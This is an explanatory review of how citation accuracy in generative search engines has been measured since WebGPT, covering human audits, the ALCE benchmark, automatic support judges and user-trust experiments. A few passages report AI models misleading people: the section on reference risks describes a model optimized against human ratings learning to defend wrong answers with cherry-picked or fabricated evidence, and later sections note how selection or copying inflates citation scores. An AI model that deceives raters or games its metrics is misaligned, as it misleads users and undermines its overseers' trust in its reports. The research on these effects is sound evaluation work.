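# Audits of citation accuracy in generative search engines since WebGPT

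## What WebGPT used references for, and how citation support is measured

A generative search engine retrieves web pages, writes its own answer to a query based on them, and cites them, usually with small numbers after the sentences. Examples include Perplexity and AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. The citations are meant to let readers check the answer. To audit citation accuracy, researchers send the system a set of queries, open the pages it cites, and judge whether each page supports the sentence that cites it.

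WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, was an early system of this kind. Its developers wanted references mainly for the people who rated its answers during training.

### How WebGPT worked

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, to a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary that includes the question, the part of the page in view, and some record of its past actions. It responds with one command, which can be to send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, search within the page, go back, or quote. Only the summary carries over to the next step.

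The model collects references by issuing a quote command with a piece of text. The browser looks for that text on the current page and, if it finds it, stores the extract with the page's title and domain name. This means WebGPT could hardly invent a source, though it could still misuse one. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command, when it runs out of actions (100 in the evaluations), or when the extracts reach a maximum total length. The model then gets the question and the extracts, and writes an answer that cites the extracts by number.

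GPT-3 could not do any of this untrained, because it had never seen the commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the better of two answers to one question. Most of these went into training a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It takes a question and an answer with its references and returns a score *r*, scaled so that

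$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher thus has a 73% chance of winning. The best version of WebGPT generates 64 answers to each question and uses the one the reward model scores highest. People preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model added little further improvement, and the main system does not use it.

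### What the preference figures leave out

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counting as half. These were strong results for 2021, but neither figure measures whether the citations support the text.

The Reddit figure cannot measure citation support. Reddit answers rarely carry citations, so the researchers removed them from WebGPT's answers to keep the comparison fair. In the other comparison, the labelers did see the references, and unsupported information was the first item on their list of things to mark down. But the result was one overall verdict per pair, so an answer with three bad citations could win because its rival had four or was less clear.

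Under the full procedure, described in an appendix to the paper, labelers were to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance, compare the two answers on several scales, and then give a final rating. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, though, the steps before the final rating were optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and only the final rating was used in training. Having the reward model predict some of the other marks as well brought little improvement. The public release of 19,578 comparisons contains questions, extracts, answers and preference scores but no claim-by-claim marks, so outsiders have to redo the annotation to calculate a support rate.

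*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 written justifications that WebGPT's labelers gave for their final ratings with 50 from experts in fields such as biology and law. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the labelers 20 times. The labelers generally judged factuality by looking for a statement in the evidence documents, and they gave more weight than the experts to whether an answer was concise and specific. The counts are only roughly comparable because the two groups judged answers to different questions.

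Nakano and colleagues also did not directly test how often WebGPT hallucinated, or made false statements that look plausible. They believed it did so less than GPT-3, because earlier work had tied retrieval to fewer hallucinations and because WebGPT roughly matched the demonstrators on factual accuracy. They didn't test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. That reason is fair, but the same difficulty limits the training signal, which came from labelers doing the same kind of reading.

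### Why references, and what could go wrong

References make answers easier to evaluate. A rater can judge whether a passage supports a claim mostly by reading the passage, whereas judging whether an arbitrary claim is true may take expertise and hours of research, and the claim may be vague. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which raises agreement between raters and makes the training data less noisy. (WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time on the overall comparison.) References also let end users follow up the sources.

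Nakano and colleagues gave two warnings, one of which was that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people may rely on them too much. Later experiments support this. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 US participants read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews and rated how much they trusted them. Adding reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken and made up. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached zero, one or five citations to a commercial chatbot's answers, some relevant and some random. Even random citations raised trust, though trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

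Nakano and colleagues also warned that training a model on rewards from labelers gives it an incentive to choose sources that labelers will find convincing, whether or not those sources fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the mechanism most clearly, though on a different task. A small model was trained to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, then optimized against a reward model built from human ratings of such arguments. After the optimization, readers given three minutes per question approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. Readers accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41%.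 The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence. The experiment did not involve web citations, and its readers had much less time than the ten minutes or so that WebGPT's labelers took.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers from models with web access. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model sort the citations into supporting, irrelevant and contradicting. In their statistical model of the votes, user preference was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285). Something else about heavily cited answers may explain part of this correlation. If it is even partly causal, a reward model trained on such votes would add almost as much to an answer's score for an irrelevant citation as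 for a supporting one.

### Measuring support directly

A few months after WebGPT, DeepMind published support figures for a similar system, GopherCite. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a 280-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, much as WebGPT was. GopherCite passed the user's question straight to Google Search and gave one verbatim quote with each answer. Raters then judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and whether the quote supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a filtered set of factual Google queries and 67% of a filtered ELI5 set. When the system declined the roughly one third of questions whose answers its reward model scored lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to top Reddit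 answers containing links 42.9% of the time. These are historical figures from test sets of not much more than 100 questions each.

WebGPT did well in later independent evaluations. For *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had annotators check 649 sentences from its answers to 100 ELI5 questions. They found 95% supported, 2% partly supported and 3% unsupported. GPT-3.5, working from the same documents, reached 85% supported. However, the annotators compared each sentence with everything WebGPT had collected, so a sentence could pass even if its own citation pointed to the wrong extract. *WebGLM* (2023), a paper on a smaller system of the same type, comes closer to testing the citations themselves. Its human raters gave WebGPT 2.837 out of 3 for citation accuracy, against 2.512 for Perplexity, on the 272 questions from OpenAI's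 demonstration site. Both studies used the kind of question on which OpenAI had trained WebGPT.

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers and 300 evaluation metrics and found inconsistent terminology and disconnected evaluation practices across the field.

The usual test of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A source supports a statement if a reader of the source would agree that, according to it, the statement is true. The reader may do a little reasoning. For example, a page that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. The test deliberately leaves out whether the statement is actually true and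 how good the source is. GopherCite's raters followed a slightly different rule and did not count an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false, whatever the quote said.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on this test. They treat each sentence as one statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support:

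$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements about the world}}$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they stand on:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer and *T_fs* the number that fully support their statement alone. *T_ps* counts partial supporters, but only where a statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. The ALCE benchmark, also from 2023, uses a variant of this rule. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

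$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an answer consists of these three sentences:

1. Cycling strengthens the heart [1] and lowers cholesterol [2].
2. It also improves sleep and reduces the risk of diabetes [3].
3. Most people can take it up at any age.

Page 1 covers only the heart, page 2 only cholesterol, and page 3 sleep but not diabetes. Pages 1 and 2 together fully support the first sentence. Page 3 only partly supports the second, which does not count, and the third sentence has no support, so recall is 1/3. The first two of the three citations count because together they fully support their sentence. The third does not count because its sentence lacks full support. Precision is therefore 2/3, and F1 is 2 × (2/9) / 1 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

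A system could raise its recall by citing every page it can find, but its precision would be low. A system that attached one perfect citation to a long answer would have 100% precision and very low recall.

The scores depend on some debatable choices. If page 1 had also covered cholesterol, citation 2 would have become redundant and precision would have dropped to 1/3, even though page 1 would have been a better source. Counting individual claims instead of sentences would give a recall of 60%, because three of the five claims in the example have support. Liu and colleagues used sentences for simplicity, since there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. They also require a citation for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "the Pope is Catholic". WebGPT's labelers could have accepted that statement, and perhaps the third sentence about cycling, as common knowledge.

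### Supported and true

Liu and colleagues measure verifiability, a term they take from Wikipedia's editing rules. An answer is verifiable if a reader can check every statement in it against a source it cites. This is different from correctness, since an answer can be true but lack supporting citations, or can repeat a false claim from a source it cites.

A supported statement is false if its source is wrong or if the answer takes the source too literally. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation makes such answers more likely, because hardly any pages say that Red Bull doesn't give people wings,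 so the system has little else to quote.

A true statement can lack support because the system attached no citation or the wrong one, or because no short passage could support it. For example, supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require the occupations of every president. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer without any documents, only 22% of its sentences were fully supported by the pages that WebGPT had collected for the same questions. Many of the other sentences may well have been true and supported by pages that nobody in the study had looked at.

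## The 2023 human audit of four search engines

In early 2023 Liu and colleagues measured citation recall and precision in four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. These systems already had a large audience; Microsoft reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which gave no in-line citations at the time. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The average recall is easy to misread because one of the four systems hardly cited anything.

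### How the audit worked

Every system received the same 1,450 queries from 12 sources. Seven of the sources, with 100 queries each, are subsets of NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google queries. The subsets differ in whether Wikipedia contains an answer and whether that answer is a paragraph, a list or a table. The other five sources supplied 150 queries each: essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, debate questions written by an OpenAI model, how-to searches based on wikiHow, and two sets of questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum. One ELI5 set came from a dataset of old questions. The researchers gathered the other set live and sent each new question to the search engines before they could index its Reddit thread, since a system that found the thread might simply have repeated the top reply.

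The team collected the answers between late February and late March 2023. They opened a separate browser session for each query, so earlier queries could not influence the result, and kept only the system's first response.

The annotators were 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they had to read the guidelines and assess five sample answers, and the researchers gave them personal feedback on their mistakes. For each answer in the audit proper, an annotator

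1. rated how fluent and how useful it was, on five-point scales and with the citations hidden,
2. struck out any sentences that needed no source, and
3. opened the cited pages, judged whether they supported the remaining sentences, and copied out the passages that did.

This took about four minutes per answer with citations, which isn't long if the answer cites several web pages.

Most answers had only one annotator. To check reliability, the researchers had three people annotate each of 250 randomly chosen answers. Any two of them agreed 82% of the time, both on whether a citation supported its sentence and on whether a sentence had full support. About half of all sentences had full support, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on full support about half the time. The judgments are therefore more reliable than guesses, but any single one is fairly noisy. Averaging over more than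 a thousand answers removes much of this noise, but not any mistakes that the annotators had in common.

### The average and the four systems

The table gives each system's results, including the average usefulness rating and the BLEU score. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of supported sentences matches the passages that support them.

| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | F1 (%) | Usefulness (1–5) | BLEU |
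|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The 51.5% is the plain mean of the four recall figures, and no system scored near it. Without YouChat, which seldom cited, the mean is 65.0%. Precision changes much less, from 74.5% to 78.1%. It was reasonable to include YouChat, which was a public product with the same stated purpose as the others. But 51.5% doesn't describe a typical generative search engine of early 2023, because about two thirds of the sentences were supported in each of the other three systems and about one in nine in YouChat.

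*Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news article from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, also changes the figure's meaning by stating that half of the responses lack supportive citations. The audit counted sentences, and the unsupported half includes sentences whose citations partly supported them.

Three of the counting rules lower recall. One requires a source even for common knowledge. Annotators could exclude questions, commands and the system's remarks about itself, but not truisms. Liu and colleagues argue that any generated statement may be wrong, and that what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. This standard is defensible, but it means recall partly measures how many obvious things a system says without a source, and the audit does not count these separately.

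Annotators also judged each sentence as a whole, so one unsupported claim made the whole sentence count as unsupported. They considered only the citations inside that sentence. If a system wrote three sentences from one page and cited it only after the last, as many human writers would, the first two counted as unsupported.

A more lenient audit would therefore have reported higher recall for all four systems. It would probably have changed precision less, because precision covers only the citations a system gave, so rules about common knowledge and missing citations hardly affect it. About a quarter of the citations given were counted as failures, including some to pages that supported part of their sentence.

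NeevaAI's scores raise a different problem because it declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the other systems declined fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI showed its answers on an ordinary page of search results, so it could omit an answer and still give the user links, whereas a chatbot has to respond. If it mostly declined hard queries, its recall is higher than it would have been on the full set. The effect is probably modest. If its recall on the declined queries had been 55.3%, the same as on the All Souls questions, its worst source, its overall recall would have been about 65% instead of 67.6%.

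### Which queries did worst

Average recall was lowest on the All Souls essay questions (44.3%), followed by the live ELI5 questions (46.0%). It was highest on Google queries that have both a paragraph answer from Wikipedia and a short answer, such as a name or date (65.9%). YouChat's low scores lower all of these averages, but without YouChat, recall on the All Souls questions is still the lowest, at 58.0%. Precision varied less, from 67.8% on the All Souls questions to 81.5% on those Google queries.

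Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieval is the cause. A system can restate and cite a page that answers the query, but if its search finds no such page, it still writes an answer and fills it with statements that none of the retrieved pages support. Hardly any web page answers "Should wealth be inheritable?" in a form that a system could restate. Some factual queries pose the same difficulty. To say how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child, a system must combine facts that pages tend to list separately, and the answers to such queries were often loosely related statements clumsily joined together.

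The audit did not test this hypothesis directly, for example by giving the systems better pages. The two ELI5 sets offer a rough check, because the systems could have found the Reddit threads for the old questions but not for the new ones. Recall was lower on the new questions for perplexity.ai (58.1% against 64.8%) and NeevaAI (61.6% against 66.6%), but nearly the same for Bing Chat (59.9% and 59.8%). The two sets also contain different questions, so the comparison supports the retrieval explanation only weakly. Another possible explanation is that essay answers contain broader sentences, which are harder for any single page to support in full.

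### Were the better-cited answers less useful?

The audit reported that systems with higher citation precision received lower usefulness ratings, a nearly perfect negative correlation (−0.96). Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating, and YouChat was the reverse.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reported what some researchers think about *biological* evolution. Its citations fully supported these statements, but the statements didn't answer the question. A system that departs further from its sources can write something that seems to answer the query but has less support. Bing Chat's BLEU score fits this explanation, since it was by far the highest at 44.1,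 compared with an average of 31.3. Across the four systems, the correlation between BLEU and precision is 0.80.

However, all these correlations rest on four points. Anyone can recompute the −0.96 from the precision and usefulness columns of the table. If precision and usefulness were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur 4 or 5 times in 100 with so few points. Liu and colleagues calculated four such correlations, pairing each of recall and precision with each of fluency and usefulness, which makes one extreme value less surprising.

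Removing a single system can change these correlations substantially. The correlation between recall and usefulness is −0.53 for all four systems but +0.96 without YouChat. The correlation between BLEU and precision falls from 0.80 to −0.41 without Bing Chat. perplexity.ai copied the least and still had the second-highest precision, so copying is not the only way to cite accurately. The −0.96 correlation changes less, to −0.78 without Bing Chat, but three data points are even weaker evidence than four. The systems also differ little in usefulness, with only 0.28 points on a five-point scale between the best and the worst.

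The audit's breakdown by query source allows a better test, by comparing kinds of query within each system. The kinds that got more precise citations also tended to get more useful answers, probably because both are easier to achieve when a good page exists for the query. Across the 12 sources, the correlation between precision and usefulness is 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.77 for perplexity.ai and 0.68 for YouChat.

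The positive correlations don't refute the copying explanation, which concerns how different systems write. But they do count against Liu's broader conclusion, given to Stanford HAI, that the most convincing statements deserve the most suspicion. Annotators rated the usefulness of whole answers, not how convincing single statements were. A correlation across individual answers would be more informative than one across systems, and the published annotations are enough to calculate one.

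### Do people reward supported citations?

The annotators rated usefulness with the citations hidden, so their ratings can't show how readers respond to visible citations. Search Arena, the comparison platform that Miroyan and colleagues ran from March to May 2025, gives evidence on a much larger scale. Its 11,650 users, from 136 countries, asked their own questions and voted on answers from 13 models.

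The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same logistic form as WebGPT's reward model. They added differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations, as predictors. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Read as log-odds, this gives an answer one unit ahead on the model's normalized scale about a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even comparison. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, which corresponds to 58%.

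Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media tended to get slightly more votes, and those that cited Wikipedia slightly fewer. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when users want news.

The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly equal in the subset of about 800 conversations, but this result is hard to interpret. The language model that sorted the citations had no category for partial support. On inspection, the "irrelevant" group included citations to sources on a related topic and citations for claims that differed only subtly from the page, which users could hardly have noticed without opening it. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, and users liked long answers. The number of contradicting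 citations had no significant effect on the votes.

Still, answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, so the trade-off between support and appeal that Liu and colleagues saw in 2023 does not appear here.

Votes of this kind can't separate the effect of citations from the effect of other differences between two answers, which requires an experiment that holds the text fixed. Li and Aral ran one in March and April 2024, using answers that Google's system had given to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average served as a trust score from 1 to 7. The links raised the score by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant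 effect.

The comparison of valid and invalid links was narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers excluded two queries because Google's own answers already misreported their sources or cited unsuitable ones. For each of the other seven answers, they prepared a version with one bad link and left the other links intact. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers in this form. The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014, which is not distinguishable from zero. So one bad link among good ones reduces trust in an answer only slightly, if at all. The experiment did not measure the effect of answers in which most links are bad.

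The type of bad link also matters. In five of the seven answers, the bad link was broken. In the other two, it led to a real but irrelevant page, which is closer to the failures that Liu and colleagues counted. The estimated change for irrelevant pages was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, which is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the whole benefit of having links.

Ding and colleagues used a stronger manipulation and got a somewhat different result. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. In the random condition, every citation came from a previous participant's question, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking. Citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but the gain was 0.268 points smaller when they were random. So people did react to irrelevant sources when all of them were irrelevant.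 Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply trust an answer more when it has more citations.

Bad citations may go unnoticed because few people check the sources. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). When they did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

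Li and Aral found that links added about six seconds and a third of a click per page. They counted all clicks on the page, so this doesn't show how often people opened a source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which included a user study, found low rates of checking on every platform it tested. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

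Checking sources seems to help those who do it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers to information-seeking questions. Participants who checked the sources became better at telling when they could rely on the AI system, but still sometimes relied on it when it was wrong.

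## ALCE and the automatic checking of citations

Human audits like the one by Liu and colleagues are expensive and hard to repeat. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that an hour of annotation for that audit cost about $15 and covered about 15 answers. A developer can afford one such audit, but comparing twenty versions of a system means paying for twenty. No one can rerun the audit itself either, because companies keep changing their products and don't publish the models or search indexes behind them.

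*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presented a benchmark that avoids both problems. ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) gives every system the same questions and the same texts to cite, and uses a second model instead of human annotators to judge whether the cited texts support the answer.

### Questions, passages and scores

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions. For example, "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty of 1783, and a good answer covers both. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li acted. ELI5, which WebGPT also used, contains questions from Reddit, most of which need an explanation.

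Systems answer the ASQA and QAMPARI questions from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the ELI5 questions from Sphere, a filtered crawl of the web from which Gao and colleagues removed Reddit pages. They split both collections into 100-word passages, 21 million from Wikipedia and 899 million from Sphere. Short passages are easier for people to check than whole web pages, and several fit into the small context windows of 2023 models. In the basic setup, a retrieval program finds the five best passages and the model writes an answer that cites them, with at most three citations per sentence.

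ALCE scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. It measures fluency with MAUVE, a statistical comparison with human-written text, which Gao and colleagues treat mainly as a sanity check. The measure of correctness depends on the dataset. For ASQA, it is the share of reference answers that appear word for word in the system's text. For QAMPARI, ALCE compares the system's list with a reference list, and five correct items are enough for full recall.

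ELI5 has no short reference answers, so an OpenAI model turned each human answer into three claims. Correctness is the share of these claims that the system's answer implies. A score of 12% therefore means that the system's answers cover about one in eight of the claims taken from the human answers, not that 88% of their content is wrong. They may make other good points instead.

### How ALCE scores citations

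ALCE checks citations with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that takes two texts and returns 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues write this as a function φ.

To calculate recall, ALCE joins all the passages a sentence cites into one text and runs TRUE on this text and the sentence. The result, 1 or 0, is the sentence's recall. A sentence without citations gets 0. ALCE then averages the recall of all the sentences in the answer.

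For precision, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations. If the sentence *s* has the set of citations *C*, a citation *c* is irrelevant when

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without this one. A citation counts as precise if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. If two passages each support the sentence alone, both count. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim.

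TRUE has no category for partial support, and this makes ALCE stricter than the human audit in some cases. Suppose a system writes "Cycling strengthens the heart, lowers cholesterol and improves sleep [1][2][3]", and the passages cover the following:

- Passage 1 covers only the heart.
- Passage 2 covers the heart and cholesterol.
- Passage 3 covers only sleep.

The three passages together support the sentence, so recall is 1 under both methods. ALCE counts passage 1 as irrelevant because it doesn't support the sentence alone, and passages 2 and 3 support the sentence without it. Passages 2 and 3 both count as relevant because the sentence loses support if either is removed. ALCE's precision is therefore 2/3. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues used, precision is 3/3, because the three passages together give full support, each gives partial support, and none gives full support alone.

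ALCE can be even harsher when citations overlap. If passages 1 and 2 both covered the heart and cholesterol, ALCE would count both as irrelevant, because removing either one alone would leave the sentence supported. Precision would fall to 1/3, although the sentence needs one of the two. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but the results were poor.

### What models scored

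The table shows some of the 2023 results, in percent. The models are now several generations old.

| System | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 11.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, five passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 14.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4, twenty passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 48.5 |
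| Llama-2-Chat 70B, five passages | 41.5 | 62.9 | 12.8 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

ChatGPT's citation recall of 51.1 on ELI5 is close to the 51.5% average in the 2023 human audit only by coincidence, since the systems, texts and counting rules all differ. When both models got five passages, GPT-4 was more correct than ChatGPT but had lower citation recall. Its citation precision was about the same on ELI5 (50.1 against 50.0) and higher on ASQA (75.6 against 72.5).

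Poor retrieval limited the ELI5 results. The top five passages contained only 9.6% of the reference claims, and even the top hundred contained only 31.8%. ChatGPT's answers covered 12.0%, slightly more than the five passages it was given, which suggests that it also used what it had learned in training.

In the last row, ChatGPT answered from its training alone, and a retrieval program then gave each sentence a citation to the most similar of the top hundred passages. On ELI5 this produced more correct answers than the basic setup but far worse citations. After reading some of the outputs, Gao and colleagues concluded that irrelevant passages easily distract a model, whereas answers from memory are often correct but resemble none of the retrieved passages. The method was also crude, because it chose passages by similarity without checking whether they supported the sentence.

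In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) got similar results for this kind of setup on ELI5, with a correctness of 18.77 and a recall of 14.55. By contrast, nobody could repeat a test of Bing Chat this way a year later. Huang, Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama-2 model to copy supporting quotes before answering, which improved citation quality by 14.21% on average, and the model surpassed ChatGPT.

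Researchers still use ALCE to compare training methods, but often against old models. *FineRef* (2026) keeps the 11-billion-parameter entailment judge and compares its method with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which have citation F1 scores of 73.1 and 71.9 on ASQA. These scores match the five-passage runs from 2023, so they are weak baselines for a 2026 system.

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best indication of progress since 2023. It tested models on questions from ASQA, ELI5 and two other datasets, and scored their citations from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same family as the 2023 ChatGPT, scored 0.724, while GPT-4o scored 0.898 and Llama-3-70b 0.909. These scores are not comparable with ALCE's because the metric is different, but they show a large improvement by 2024. The models were also given the passages to cite, which is easier than searching the live web.

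### Does the metric agree with people?

Gao and colleagues had human annotators judge three systems' answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. ALCE's verdicts matched the annotators' in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The automatic check did worst at finding irrelevant citations, where annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its flags. Part of the disagreement arose because the annotators accepted any citation that gave at least partial support to a fully supported sentence, a more lenient rule than that of either ALCE or the 2023 audit.

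A judge that is wrong about one sentence in seven can still produce accurate averages, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected sentences cancel out. ChatGPT's recall in the ASQA sample was 75.3 according to ALCE and 74.7 according to the annotators.

The metric's errors no longer cancel out when it also selects the answers. In the "best of four" setup, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA this raised recall to 83.9 according to ALCE, a gain of 8.6 points, but only to 79.3 according to the annotators, a gain of 4.6. Selection favors answers with good citations, but also answers whose bad citations TRUE wrongly accepted. On ELI5 the annotators confirmed more of the gain, 8.9 points out of 10.2. WebGPT runs the same risk when it uses a reward model to select from 64 answers.

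A system can also easily get a high citation score by copying. Gao and colleagues tried returning the top passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got 99.4% for both recall and precision on ASQA. They argue that this copying shows up in the other scores. Fluency, measured with MAUVE, fell from 66.6 to 20.8, but correctness fell only from 40.4 to 35.1. Detecting the copying therefore depends mostly on MAUVE, which they describe as sensitive to length. Copying just the first two sentences of the passage kept fluency high (67.2) and citation scores at 98.7%, but correctness dropped to 18.9.

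### Later tests of automatic judges

TRUE does worse on text from real products. AttributionBench combines seven sets of human judgments, including those from the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, and balances them so that half of the statements are supported. Its main measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and random guessing would score about 50. On the audit's data, TRUE scored 68.5. GPT-4 scored 59.8 when it answered directly and 71.7 when it reasoned first.

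GPT-4's main error was accepting unsupported statements. It accepted about two thirds of them when answering directly and still nearly two fifths with reasoning. TRUE accepted about a third, but it also rejected almost a third of the supported statements.

Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. The model had missed a detail or failed to draw an inference in over 66% of them. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract. ALCE avoids this mismatch by giving people and TRUE the same short passages, which may partly explain their better agreement.

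Fine-tuning on human judgments helped a lot, bringing GPT-3.5 to 82.0 on the audit data. Pairs of the original annotators agreed only 82% of the time, so a judge may not be able to score much higher on such labels.

A judge may also favor text from its own family of models. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging attribution in New Bing's answers, but cautions against reading too much into the result because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4.

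The largest comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on nearly 11,000 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, from 45 submissions. Both GPT-4o and the judges labelled each pair as full, partial or no support. When people judged from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. When they saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%, though they may simply have deferred to it.

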